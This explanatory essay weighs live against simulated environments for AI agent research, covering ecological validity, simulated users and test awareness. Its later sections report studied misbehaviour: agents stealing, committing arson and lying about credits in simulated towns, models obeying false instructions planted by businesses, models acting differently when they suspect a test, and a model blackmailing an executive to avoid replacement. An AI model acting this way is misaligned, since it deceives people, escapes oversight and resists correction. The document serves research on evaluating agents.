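# Live or simulated environments for AI agent research: realism against harm to outsiders

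## The choice of environment and what ecological validity means

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, such as a browser, an email account or a command line, that acts over many steps towards a goal. To study what agents can do and what goes wrong, researchers need an environment for them to act in. The environment can be live, meaning the agent's actions reach real services, markets or people, or it can be simulated. Some researchers hold that only live access shows how agents behave. Others hold that a good simulation shows enough, and that a live test risks harming outsiders, the people and organisations affected by an experiment they didn't agree to join.

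### What an environment supplies

A list of questions can serve as a test of a chatbot, but usually not of an agent, because what an agent does at one step changes what it meets at the next. If it spends most of its money on cola on Monday, it has a full fridge and little money on Tuesday. Static tests can probe prerequisites such as planning or picking the right tool. But as Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, these tests do not by themselves measure how an agent's actions change what it later observes.

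Those later observations come from the environment. It supplies websites to read, services that carry out orders, and other people, or software playing their role, who answer, haggle and sometimes lie. It also supplies the consequences of the agent's actions, such as a delivery or a complaint in the inbox.

The environment affects even an agent that only reads. BrowseComp, a test of web research, has no fixed collection of documents, so a score depends partly on what the search service returned that day. BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed set of verified documents. Zhu and colleagues note that on the live web, a wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell whether the model reasoned badly or the web failed to provide the evidence.

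### One shop in four environments

Running a small shop is a convenient example because the startup Andon Labs has put agents in charge of both simulated and real shops.

In a simulated environment, the researchers invent everything the agent meets. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the Andon Labs benchmark of the same name, in which the agent runs a vending machine business for one simulated year. It manages stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Some suppliers are adversarial and some deliveries come late. No real person is waiting for those deliveries or losing money, so researchers can easily put each model through the year five times and average the scores. Many simulated environments also contain simulated users, which are language models playing the humans the agent deals with.

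A mirrored environment is a working copy of a real site or network, cut off from the original. The shop agent would log in to a copy of a wholesaler's website, with the same catalogue and checkout, but its order would never reach the wholesaler. WebArena is a mirrored environment for web browsing, made up of websites that researchers host themselves, and Zhu and colleagues cite it as proof that a web environment can be both realistic and reproducible. A copied site doesn't reproduce the wholesaler's staff, such as a clerk who phones to check whether the agent meant to order 4,000 cans.

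A hybrid design keeps some real elements and replaces those that could harm outsiders. The fridge and the snacks might be real, while a researcher answers the agent's emails to the wholesaler. That researcher is a staged counterpart, someone the agent takes for an independent business. The customers might be consenting testers, people who have agreed to deal with the agent for the study. An office is a natural place for such a shop. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs installed an AI-operated vending machine at the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic describes the move from the simulated business to the physical world as a logical next step.

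Within a year, the project had grown into shops and cafés open to the public. At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent named Luna handles hiring, stock, pricing, customers and vendors, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and left the rest to Luna, which advertised for staff and held phone interviews, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. The shop is a fully live environment. Its suppliers and job applicants are outsiders unless they have been told about the experiment and have agreed to it.

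Running an agent live reveals problems that few people would think to write into a simulation. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays Andon Labs' account of Mona, an agent at a café in Stockholm. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too fast, its solution was 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes, though they were meant for fresh sandwiches.

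### Brunswik's term and what became of it

Supporters of live testing often appeal to ecological validity, the degree to which a test's conditions resemble the conditions its conclusions are about. The term comes from psychology, where it originally had a narrower meaning.

Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s in his work on perception. An organism has no direct access to an object and has to infer it from cues, such as an image on the retina. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) explains that the ecological validity of a cue was the correlation between the cue and the object it points to. The closer this correlation is to 1, the more the organism can rely on the cue, and a cue with a correlation near 0 is useless.

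This applies quite well to a shop agent. A tidy website is a cue that a supplier is honest, and in any given market the two correlate to some degree. In a simulation, the designers set the strength of that correlation, whether or not they mean to. If every fraudster in the simulated market writes in broken English, the agent will seem better at spotting fraud than it really is.

Brunswik used the term "representative design" for something much closer to what people now call ecological validity. It rests on a rule from sampling theory that researchers may generalise only to the people and circumstances they have sampled. According to Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, psychologists followed this rule for people but ignored it for circumstances. In studies of how well people judge character, researchers would recruit from 50 to several hundred judges, often give them a single person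 to judge, and then draw conclusions about how well people judge others in general. Agent research can make the same mistake. If researchers run a model five times in one simulated vending business, they have five samples of the model's behaviour but have tested it in only one small business.

Brunswik put his own advice into practice in a 1939 laboratory experiment with rats. Mazes at the time usually rewarded one choice every time and the other never. He argued that cues in nature are only more or less probable, so he built a maze that added this one missing feature by making the rewards uncertain. He found a threshold at which uncertainty affected learning.

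Researchers who use the term in its later, looser sense skip that step. By 1998 psychologists routinely called their work ecologically valid because it somehow resembled the "real world", a notion that Hammond called absurd. He proposed instead listing the variables that, according to theory, would critically change the result if an experimenter ignored them.

Complaints about artificial test environments go back at least to the end of the nineteenth century, when Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened at the push of a latch and timed their escapes. Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not be expected to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had found no concrete fault in the boxes: "He simply names them unnatural." Holleman and colleagues, who retell the quarrel, side with Thorndike. They want researchers to study "cake-baking attention" and "waiting-room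 attention" before making claims about attention in the real world. An agent study that followed this advice might make a claim about agents that haggle by email with dishonest suppliers, then show that its test contained that kind of haggling and dishonesty.

Another definition, from the developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, depends on the researcher's purpose. An experiment has ecological validity to the extent that the environment its subjects experience has the properties the investigator supposes it to have. By this definition, a laboratory room is a good place to study how children react to a strange situation but a poor place to study how they behave at home, and a live setting is not automatically valid. The definition also shows why evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, is a problem of validity. The researcher supposes that the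 agent takes the shop to be real, but the agent may not.

### Resemblance, generalisation and surface realism

The everyday term also conflates realism with the power to generalise, though a study can have one without the other. Pinson, Janowski and Gross (2025), in *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity*, searched the publications of the engineering society IEEE and found 118 papers with the phrase in the title or abstract. In 44 of them it never appeared in the body of the paper, and another 37 used it without defining it. Of the rest, 15 used it to mean a kind of realism, 11 used it to mean the power to generalise, and the others meant something else or a mixture.

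Pinson and colleagues would replace the term "ecological validity" with two others. External validity is the extent to which results from one context generalise to another. Mundane realism is how closely an experiment resembles everyday conditions. Realism is a property of the method, and a more realistic method does not guarantee more valid results.

Ecological validity is still a usable term if the researcher says which feature of the real setting the test has to match. A simulated wholesaler with the right logo, current prices and a few plausible typos has surface realism, but if it never refuses an offer, it lacks the feature that matters to a study of haggling. A bare text interface with a stubborn supplier behind it is more ecologically valid for that study. External validity is a further question, and answering it requires comparing the test with the setting its conclusions are about.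 Pinson and colleagues warn that data from that setting are often unavailable. Andon Market is a real San Francisco boutique, but its results may still not hold for a pharmacy in Leeds or for next year's model.

The right amount of contact with the outside world also depends on what researchers want to compare. Zhu and colleagues answer the objection that closed-off environments sacrifice ecological validity by arguing that comparing two models requires matched conditions, much as engineers test two wings in the same airflow. Two models that ran Andon Market in different months would meet different customers. Complete products can be compared under live conditions, as long as they have the same kinds of task, access and budget. Zhu and colleagues consider controlled and live tests complementary, and want researchers to state the conditions that produced each result.

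### What can happen and how often it happens

The psychologist Douglas Mook made the best-known defence of artificial experiments in 1983. He argued that critics faulted many experiments for failing to generalise to the real world when the experimenters had never meant them to. A researcher may want to test a theory about what should happen in the laboratory. An artificial experiment can also show what can happen, even if it rarely does. When researchers do generalise, the artificial setting can sometimes strengthen the conclusion.

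In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter ordered volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. The textbook account in W. W. Norton's *The Criteria of Sound Research* acknowledges that external validity was poor in the sense that few people ever face such an order. But the study still helps to explain why people outside the laboratory have harmed others on command.

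Hammond thought that the indifference of some experimenters to generalising was the hardest objection for representative design to meet. He saw an impasse, and asked that authors at least make their position clear. For agents, the answer depends on the claim. "An agent can pay a forged invoice" needs one recorded case, and a crude simulation will do. "Agents pay a forged invoice once in every thousand" is a claim about a rate, and a rate has two ingredients:

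$$\text{rate of a behaviour} = \sum_{s} P(s) \times P(\text{behaviour} \mid s)$$

Here *s* is a kind of situation, the first factor is how often it comes up, and the second is how often the agent shows the behaviour when it does. Suppose an agent pays 30% of the forged invoices it receives. In a simulation where one invoice in five is forged, the forgeries it pays will make up 6% of all invoices. In a market where one invoice in a thousand is forged, they will make up 0.03%. The rates differ by a factor of 200, although the agent is the same.

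A researcher who knows the true share of forgeries can correct for this, but not for a situation that nobody thought to simulate, because it contributes nothing to the estimate. A live shop encounters real situations, though only those that arise on one street in one season. It also provides only a single run, which is weak evidence about events that occur once in ten thousand orders. Estimating a rate well requires both realistic conditions and many repetitions, which are hard to get in the same test.

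A similar distinction applies to capability and propensity. Capability is what an agent can do when pushed, and propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. A researcher who measures capability may coach the agent, give it extra attempts and point it at the target. The task has to be as hard as its real-world counterpart, but the rest of the setting can be bare. Coaching ruins a measurement of propensity. The agent needs ordinary instructions, the usual pressures and temptations, and no sign of a test, since altering any of these could change its choice. Measuring propensity therefore calls for a realistic setting, especially when the researcher wants a rate. Mook's defence still applies if the aim is only to show that an agent will sometimes lie to a supplier unprompted.

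### The two positions as arguments

The case for live access runs as follows.

1. Decisions about whether and how to use agents rest on how those agents will behave in the world.
2. An agent's behaviour depends on features of its environment.
3. Some of those features are ones that nobody knows how to simulate, and perhaps ones that nobody has listed.
4. A test that lacks such a feature cannot show how the agent will behave where the feature is present.
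5. Therefore these decisions need evidence from live environments.

The case for simulation starts from the same dependence of behaviour on environment and ends elsewhere.

1. For any particular question about an agent, only some features of the environment affect the answer.
2. Researchers can find out which features these are and copy them.
3. A test with the right features gives the same answer as a live test would.
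4. A live test can impose costs on outsiders, who have not agreed to bear them.
5. Researchers should not impose such costs when a harmless test would answer the question, a principle close to the consent rules of research ethics.
6. Therefore researchers should use simulated environments.

The factual dispute is whether researchers can identify everything that drives an agent's behaviour and copy it in a simulation. Harm to outsiders is a premise only in the argument for simulation, so someone could accept every premise about realism in the argument for live access and still object to a particular live test.

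## Simulated and mirrored environments, and how closely they match the real thing

Researchers can partly test whether they have copied everything that drives an agent's behaviour by running the same agent in the imitation and the original, then comparing the results. Two teams have done this for simulated users. The evidence for websites is less direct. Simulated markets and towns of agents often have no original to compare with, so readers have to judge them by their design.

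### Copied websites

WebArena, a mirrored environment from 2023, consists of an online shop, a social forum, a code-sharing site, a content management system and a map service. To make it realistic, the designers used open-source software that many real sites run on and imported data from real sites (*WebArena*, 2023). In one task, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan an efficient route between them on the map, and write the route into a file in the right code repository.

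There are 812 such tasks, and a program scores each attempt by functional correctness, meaning whether the job got done, by whatever path, according to *SkillWeaver* (2025), which used the benchmark. This scoring is easy for researchers who own the site and can look inside it, but they can't look inside Amazon's database to see what an agent ordered. People complete about 78% of the tasks and the best agents 35 to 45%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), though newer models have probably passed that range.

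WebArena avoids live sites because they show CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, and change their content and settings without notice. But an agent that books real hotel rooms will meet those CAPTCHAs, and a WebArena score can't predict how it will cope with them.

### A market with a known best answer

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated environment in which the researchers invented even the menus. Each customer and each business has its own agent. The customer's agent can search for businesses, message them and pay, and the business's agent answers questions and makes offers. In the larger version, 100 customers look for food among 300 Mexican restaurants, and there is a similar market for building contractors.

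One customer, Alice Babel, wants a crispy flautas plate at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Search results show only names and descriptions, so her agent has to ask about the rest. The researchers score a purchase as follows:

$$\text{utility} = V \times F - P$$

*V* is what the meal is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price paid. Suppose flautas cost $11 on average, so that *V* is $22. A full match at $10 leaves Alice $12 better off. The same plate at a restaurant without live music leaves her $10 worse off, because a partial match earns no credit. Consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' utilities.

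Because the researchers wrote every menu, they can calculate the highest welfare that any set of purchases could reach, and what customers would get from a crude rule such as always buying the cheapest matching dish. Nobody knows these figures for a real delivery app.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the maximum welfare. The agents did worse with an ordinary keyword search, and worse still with longer lists of results. Going from 3 results to 100 cut welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

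All the models also favoured whichever offer arrived first. They accepted the first offer 60 to 100% of the time and the third one rarely, which gave fast repliers a 10- to 30-fold advantage in most cases. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from replying quickly than from improving what they sell.

The researchers also had businesses lie. Some falsely claimed a Michelin listing, and one added a fake emergency message to its description saying that health inspectors had closed a rival over an *E. coli* outbreak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these manipulations, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to businesses that planted false instructions. On a real platform, the same experiment would have spread a false food-poisoning rumour about a real restaurant.

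These results show what can happen in such a market, but how often it would happen in a real one depends partly on things the simulation leaves out. Bansal and colleagues note that their market is static, meaning that neither the agents nor the market learns from past purchases. A real customer whose agent kept accepting the first mediocre offer would probably change the agent's instructions.

### Five towns of ten agents

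The company Emergence AI built simulated towns to see what agents do over weeks. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five towns in parallel, each with ten agents. The towns had the same places, rules, jobs and starting resources, and differed only in the models behind the agents. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four.

The agents could keep diaries, pass laws at the town hall and trade credits, and they had to earn energy to stay alive. They could also punch each other, steal and burn down buildings, although the rules forbade these acts. Each run lasted up to 15 days. The crime figures below come from Emergence AI's own web report, *Emergence World*.

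| Model behind the agents | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (town died out in about 4 days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (town died out within 7 days) |
| All four mixed | 352 | 3 |

For the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues count 237 crimes instead of 352. The numbers varied between runs of the same town, which may explain the difference. Both accounts describe one representative run per town, although the company ran each town several times and reports that the overall pattern held.

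Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on which other agents it lives with. The Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other and in 0.4% when they lived in the mixed town. The difference is large, but it comes from three agents in one run. The company also stresses in its web report that Claude agents turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed town. In the paper, the two Claude agents there committed 3 violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent, which is very weak evidence of corruption.

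The Claude town had no crime, but in 18 verified cases its agents begged others for credits, claiming to have none when the town's ledger showed that they had some. Akkil and colleagues could verify this because the simulation records every balance. They had used a language model to look for deception, and the records confirmed only 12 of the 28 cases it flagged in the mixed town. In some of the false alarms, agents were truthfully reporting a theft or a fire.

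The towns and inhabitants on Akkil and colleagues' platform are invented, and the victims of arson are other agents. Akkil and colleagues nevertheless describe the platform as "not a sandbox", because it receives live weather, news and web pages. These live feeds make experiments harder to repeat, so researchers can switch the feeds off. In the five-town study, every town received weather and news on the same schedule.

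### What resetting a world makes possible

The five-town design shows the main attraction of a simulation, which is that researchers can start the same world again with one thing changed. Suppose *a* and *b* are the true abilities of two agents, and *e* is whatever the environment adds to or takes from each agent's score during its run. Then

$$\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B = (a - b) + (e_A - e_B) + \text{chance}$$

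On a live site, the researcher doesn't know how much the environment affects an agent's score. If agent A books a flight on Monday, the airline adds a CAPTCHA on Tuesday and agent B fails on Wednesday, B looks worse than A because the site changed. Starting both agents from the same saved copy of the site gives them the same environment, so its effect cancels out when their scores are compared, as long as it doesn't favour one agent over the other.

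Even then, results can vary by chance. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, February 2026) points out that models aren't fully repeatable even when developers turn off deliberate randomness. Tiny rounding differences between computations can change a word, which over a long run can lead to different actions. Researchers therefore have to run each agent several times from the same starting point and average the results, as Bansal and colleagues did with five runs of their market.

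Zhu and colleagues want test environments to be static and versioned, like software. Their main example is BrowseComp. When researchers built BrowseComp-Plus, its fixed counterpart, they found that a substantial portion of the original tasks had become impossible because the websites were outdated or inaccessible.

Zhu and colleagues concede that sandboxes sacrifice ecological validity, since real environments keep changing. They respond that sandbox tests complement real deployment rather than replace it. They also consider real environments ethically unacceptable for adversarial tasks, such as testing whether an agent can attack computer systems, because the damage to other people's systems may be irreversible.

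This is a good defence of sandboxes for comparing models, but it doesn't show how much validity a particular sandbox loses. Most researchers can ignore a loss of 2 percentage points, but not one of 30. Measuring the loss requires comparing the sandbox with the original.

### Simulated users against real people

The most thorough comparison concerns τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. A language model plays the customer. Afterwards, a program checks whether the company's database is in the right state.

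Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 crowd workers. The workers chatted with the agent in assigned roles, such as a traveller who needs a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Three separate groups covered all 165 tasks, which let the researchers measure how much people differ. Then 31 simulated users did the same tasks with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

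The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people as customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models in that role, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". Simulated customers tend to give all the relevant information at once, while a real customer might write only that they need help with a return. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. GPT-4o was also polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. When the agent was unhelpful, people complained, while simulated customers often suggested another approach.

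The study's four models specially trained to imitate users or sound human erred in the opposite direction, with success rates below the human figure. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role instructions, since they didn't behave like real customers either.

The researchers measured the gap in several ways. For each habit, such as politeness, they compared its frequency *M* in the simulated user with its frequency *H* in people:

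$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

For GPT-4o's politeness this comes to 2 × 15.3 / (49 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. A second measure, adapted from Seshadri and colleagues' study described below, concerns whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulated user as with people. It sorts tasks into five bands of difficulty and takes the average gap:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left| p_{\text{sim}}(b) - p_{\text{human}}(b) \right|$$

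Here $n_b$ is the number of tasks in band *b*, *N* is the total number of tasks, and the two *p* terms are the agent's success rates with the simulated user and with people. Finally, people and simulated users filled in the same survey about the agent, and the simulated users generally rated it more favorably.

Averaging all these measures gives an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Generally more capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

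The separate measures are more informative than the index. GPT-4o had a calibration error of 0.096, close to the 0.081 between groups of people, although its communication style scored only 31.5 out of 100. GPT-5.1 sounded more like a person but had a higher calibration error, 0.172. So some of the differences between simulated and real customers may be cosmetic, since a habit like saying "please" too often matters only if it changes what the agent does.

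Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied τ-bench's shop tasks in *Lost in Simulation*, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first changed only the language model that played the customer, which shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. A 5-point lead on a leaderboard could therefore disappear if the organisers picked another model to play the customer.

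They then compared simulated customers with real ones at different levels of difficulty. The simulated customers made the agent look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones. Such errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of hard tasks and 60% of moderate ones with real people, but on 20% and 70% with simulated customers. If there are as many hard tasks as moderate ones, the average is 45% in both cases, and a researcher who compared only averages would see no error in the simulation.

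Part of this pattern could be a statistical artefact if the difficulty labels come from simulated runs, as they do in Zhou and colleagues' version of the measure. Tasks that look hardest in simulation will include some where the simulated customers did unusually badly, so people will tend to do better on them. Labelling difficulty with separate human conversations would avoid this.

Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated customers were worst at imitating speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). According to the summary in *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), agents succeeded less often with AAVE speakers than with speakers of Standard American English, and the gap grew with age. An agent that passes its simulated test might still serve some customers noticeably worse than others.

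Replacing the simulated customer would not fix the scoring, which has its own problems. Of the conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failures, participants considered 70.6% successful. Of those it marked as successes, they considered a third unsuccessful or only partly successful. The program may be right in some of these cases, since a customer can't see the database and may leave happy with the wrong booking. But Caban also cites a finding that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks, presumably because many requests should be refused. Caban argues, as a heuristic rather than a proven law, that such flaws multiply. If a benchmark keeps 70% of the valid signal in its tasks, 80% in its simulated users and 75% in its scoring, it keeps only 42% overall.

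### Live websites

There is no equally clean comparison for websites. Mind2Web, an older dataset, contains recordings of people doing 2,000 tasks on 137 real sites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to the live web with Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 sites, in which human judges decided whether the agents had succeeded. The operators of those sites are outsiders, though the main burden on them was probably some automated traffic.

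The agents scored far below their published results on an earlier test, WebVoyager. Most of the recent agents didn't beat SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 and OpenAI's Operator.

WebVoyager also used real websites, so a move from simulated to real websites does not explain the drop. A test on the live web can therefore still overstate agents' abilities, for example through easy tasks or generous grading. To measure what a copied website leaves out, researchers would have to give agents the same tasks on the copy and on the original, and none of these studies did so.

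*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a later run of Online-Mind2Web with 12 models and two sets of agent software, SeeAct and Browser-Use. GPT-5 scored highest, with 42.3% in SeeAct at a cost of $171. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% in Browser-Use, for $1,577, and 36.7% in SeeAct, for $246. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are not a guide to current agents. They are also hard to compare with those of Xue and colleagues, because the websites may have changed between the two studies and researchers cannot reset them.

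### How an easy simulator can reverse a ranking

If a simulator raises every agent's score by 14 points, researchers can still use it to tell which agent is better, but the ranking may be wrong if it raises some agents' scores more than others.

Suppose there are two kinds of customer. Easy customers state everything they want in their first message, and difficult ones are vague and impatient. Agent A is excellent with easy customers but does very badly with difficult ones. Agent B is a little worse with easy customers and much better with difficult ones. To use invented numbers, 90% of customers are easy in the simulation, compared with half in reality.

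| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with easy customers | 95% | 85% |
| Success with difficult customers | 40% | 65% |
| Score in the simulation (90% easy) | 89.5% | 83% |
| Score with real customers (50% easy) | 67.5% | 75% |

Agent A wins the simulated test by 6.5 points and loses by 7.5 points with real customers. If *q* is the share of easy customers, the agents tie when

$$0.95q + 0.40(1-q) = 0.85q + 0.65(1-q)$$

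which gives *q* ≈ 0.71. Any test with a larger share of easy customers than that picks the wrong agent. More runs would not help, since they would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

Zhou and colleagues used a single agent in their comparison, so they show that simulated customers are easier than real ones, but not that any published ranking is wrong. Still, developers who tune their agents against simulated customers have a reason to build something like agent A, because it gets the higher score and the simulation rarely exposes its weakness.

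### Correcting the gap, and where nobody has measured it

Defenders of simulation can reply that once researchers have measured a gap, they can correct for it. Zhou and colleagues recommend something along these lines. Researchers would test agents broadly with simulated users, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard ones. They would then report whether the ranking and the main conclusions survive. One simple way to turn such a check into a correction is

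$$\text{corrected score} = \text{simulated score on all tasks} + \text{average of (human} - \text{simulated) on the checked tasks}$$

In the invented example, people would find agent A performing about 22 points below its simulated score and agent B about 8 points below. Subtracting each agent's gap from its simulated score gives roughly the true scores and the right ranking. Each agent needs its own correction, because subtracting A's 22-point gap from both scores would wrongly leave A ahead. The check also has to include enough tasks, because chance alone can move each correction by several points when there are only 100.

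Correcting the score seems easier than fixing the simulator. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a more realistic role description for GPT-5-mini and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more like real people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. They call this a small first experiment and don't rule out that better prompts could help.

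A correction also applies only to the kind of situation where the gap was measured. Zhou and colleagues studied one mostly English-speaking American population in single customer-service conversations, and they warn against extending their results to coding, web browsing or medicine.

One large gap in the evidence is how closely simulations match reality over long runs. Small errors may add up, especially when a language model generates the whole environment, including each web page or computer response, as the agent goes along. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites accuracy of about 99% for single steps in structured text worlds. At that rate, if errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance of a flawless run is about 37% for 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 0.004% for 1,000 steps. Not every error matters, but if a shop burns down and the simulation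 shows it still standing on day 3, the run no longer tests whether an agent can run a shop. Emergence AI's towns avoid this problem because they ran on ordinary software, for 15 days, but there is no real town of ten agents to compare them with.

The comparisons also leave out hostile people. The crowd workers in Zhou and colleagues' study could be curt or annoyed, but they were playing customers with ordinary requests and had no money to gain by cheating the agent. The liars in Magentic Marketplace used tactics the researchers had written in advance. A real fraudster who fails with a fake Michelin listing will try another tactic, perhaps one no researcher has thought of.

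Crowds are even harder to simulate. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that putting many believable simulated people together doesn't produce a believable society. Group behaviour depends heavily on institutions and platforms. The same population can behave very differently under another recommendation algorithm or voting rule, but many simulations reduce such things to agents sending each other messages. Li and Tao add that researchers often support claims about simulated crowds with a few selected transcripts. When records of a real crowd exist, researchers sometimes check whether the simulation reproduces its overall patterns, such as how far a rumour spreads. But a simulation can reproduce those patterns for the wrong reasons, and it may then give the wrong answer when the rules change.

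## Agents that suspect they are being tested

The strongest technical argument for live access is that an agent may realise it is in a simulation and change its behaviour, which can mislead researchers even if the prices, suppliers and customers are realistic. An agent that believes an invoice is fake may pay it without checking it, because no real money is at stake, or check it with unusual care, because someone is probably watching.

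Suppose the agent suspects a test in a share *s* of its test runs. Let $b_T$ be how often it misbehaves in those runs, and $b_R$ how often it misbehaves when it takes the situation for real. If it never suspects a test in real use, then

$$\text{measured rate} - \text{real rate} = s\,(b_T - b_R)$$

A test overstates how well an agent normally behaves if suspecting a test improves its behavior, and understates it if the suspicion makes the agent reckless. If suspicion doesn't change the agent's behavior, it causes no error, however often the agent recognizes the test.

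### Orne's obliging subjects

Psychologists have had the same problem with human subjects. In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962), the psychiatrist Martin Orne described asking subjects to add neighbouring numbers on 2,000 sheets of random digits. He wanted a task so dull that they would refuse to continue, but they were still working after five and a half hours, when the experimenter gave up. In another version, subjects kept working for hours even though they had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. When asked later, they said they had thought it was an endurance test or something similar.

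Orne called the cues that suggest an experiment's purpose its "demand characteristics". He thought most subjects wanted to be good subjects, so they worked out what the experiment was for and tried to help.

Subjects can also become reckless. In 1965 Orne and Frederick Evans reported that hypnotised people would reach for a venomous snake or throw acid at an assistant when told to. People who were only pretending to be hypnotised did the same. They explained afterwards that they had assumed the experimenters wouldn't let anyone get hurt.

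### How well models recognise a test

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, *EvalDetectBench*, 2026). The best model still did worse than a simple human baseline (*Xeno-Interpretability*, 2026).

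Li and colleagues then built a new benchmark from 746 transcripts. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. But the scores depend partly on which real conversations the researchers collect. Every judge found conversations written by Claude models more lifelike than those by other models, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in the judges' answers.

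These scores are closer to an upper limit on suspicion than to a measurement of it, because the researchers ask the model outright whether it is being tested, and an agent restocking a fridge is not asked that. Counting how often agents mention a test in their reasoning gives a lower limit, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In all six models studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity.

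The newest system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models, suggest that the problem is growing. Using tools that read Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity, Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema quotes these figures and objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

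The outside evaluator Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment, the newsletter Transformer reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also lists evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment tests can show.

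Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model so often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of another model because it appeared to know it was being tested.

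### Suspicion can improve conduct or worsen it

In the best-known comparison, from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 handled email for a fictional company. It learned that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail seemed the only way to avoid replacement. In one version, they also told the model to first work out whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment.

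In 500 runs, the model stated that it was in a test 64.8% of the time, that the situation was real 21.4% of the time, and neither in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs it called a test (about 21 of 324) and 55.1% of those it called real (about 59 of 107).

Across all the runs with a verdict, the blackmail rate was about 19%, a third of the rate in the runs the model called real. If the verdict caused the difference, the overall rate greatly understates how often the model would blackmail if it always believed the scenario was real. But the researchers didn't assign the verdicts. Something else, such as how closely the model followed the story in a given run, could have affected both its verdict and its conduct. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. The company was fictional in every run, so the results compare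 the model's behavior under different stated beliefs within a simulation and don't include a live test.

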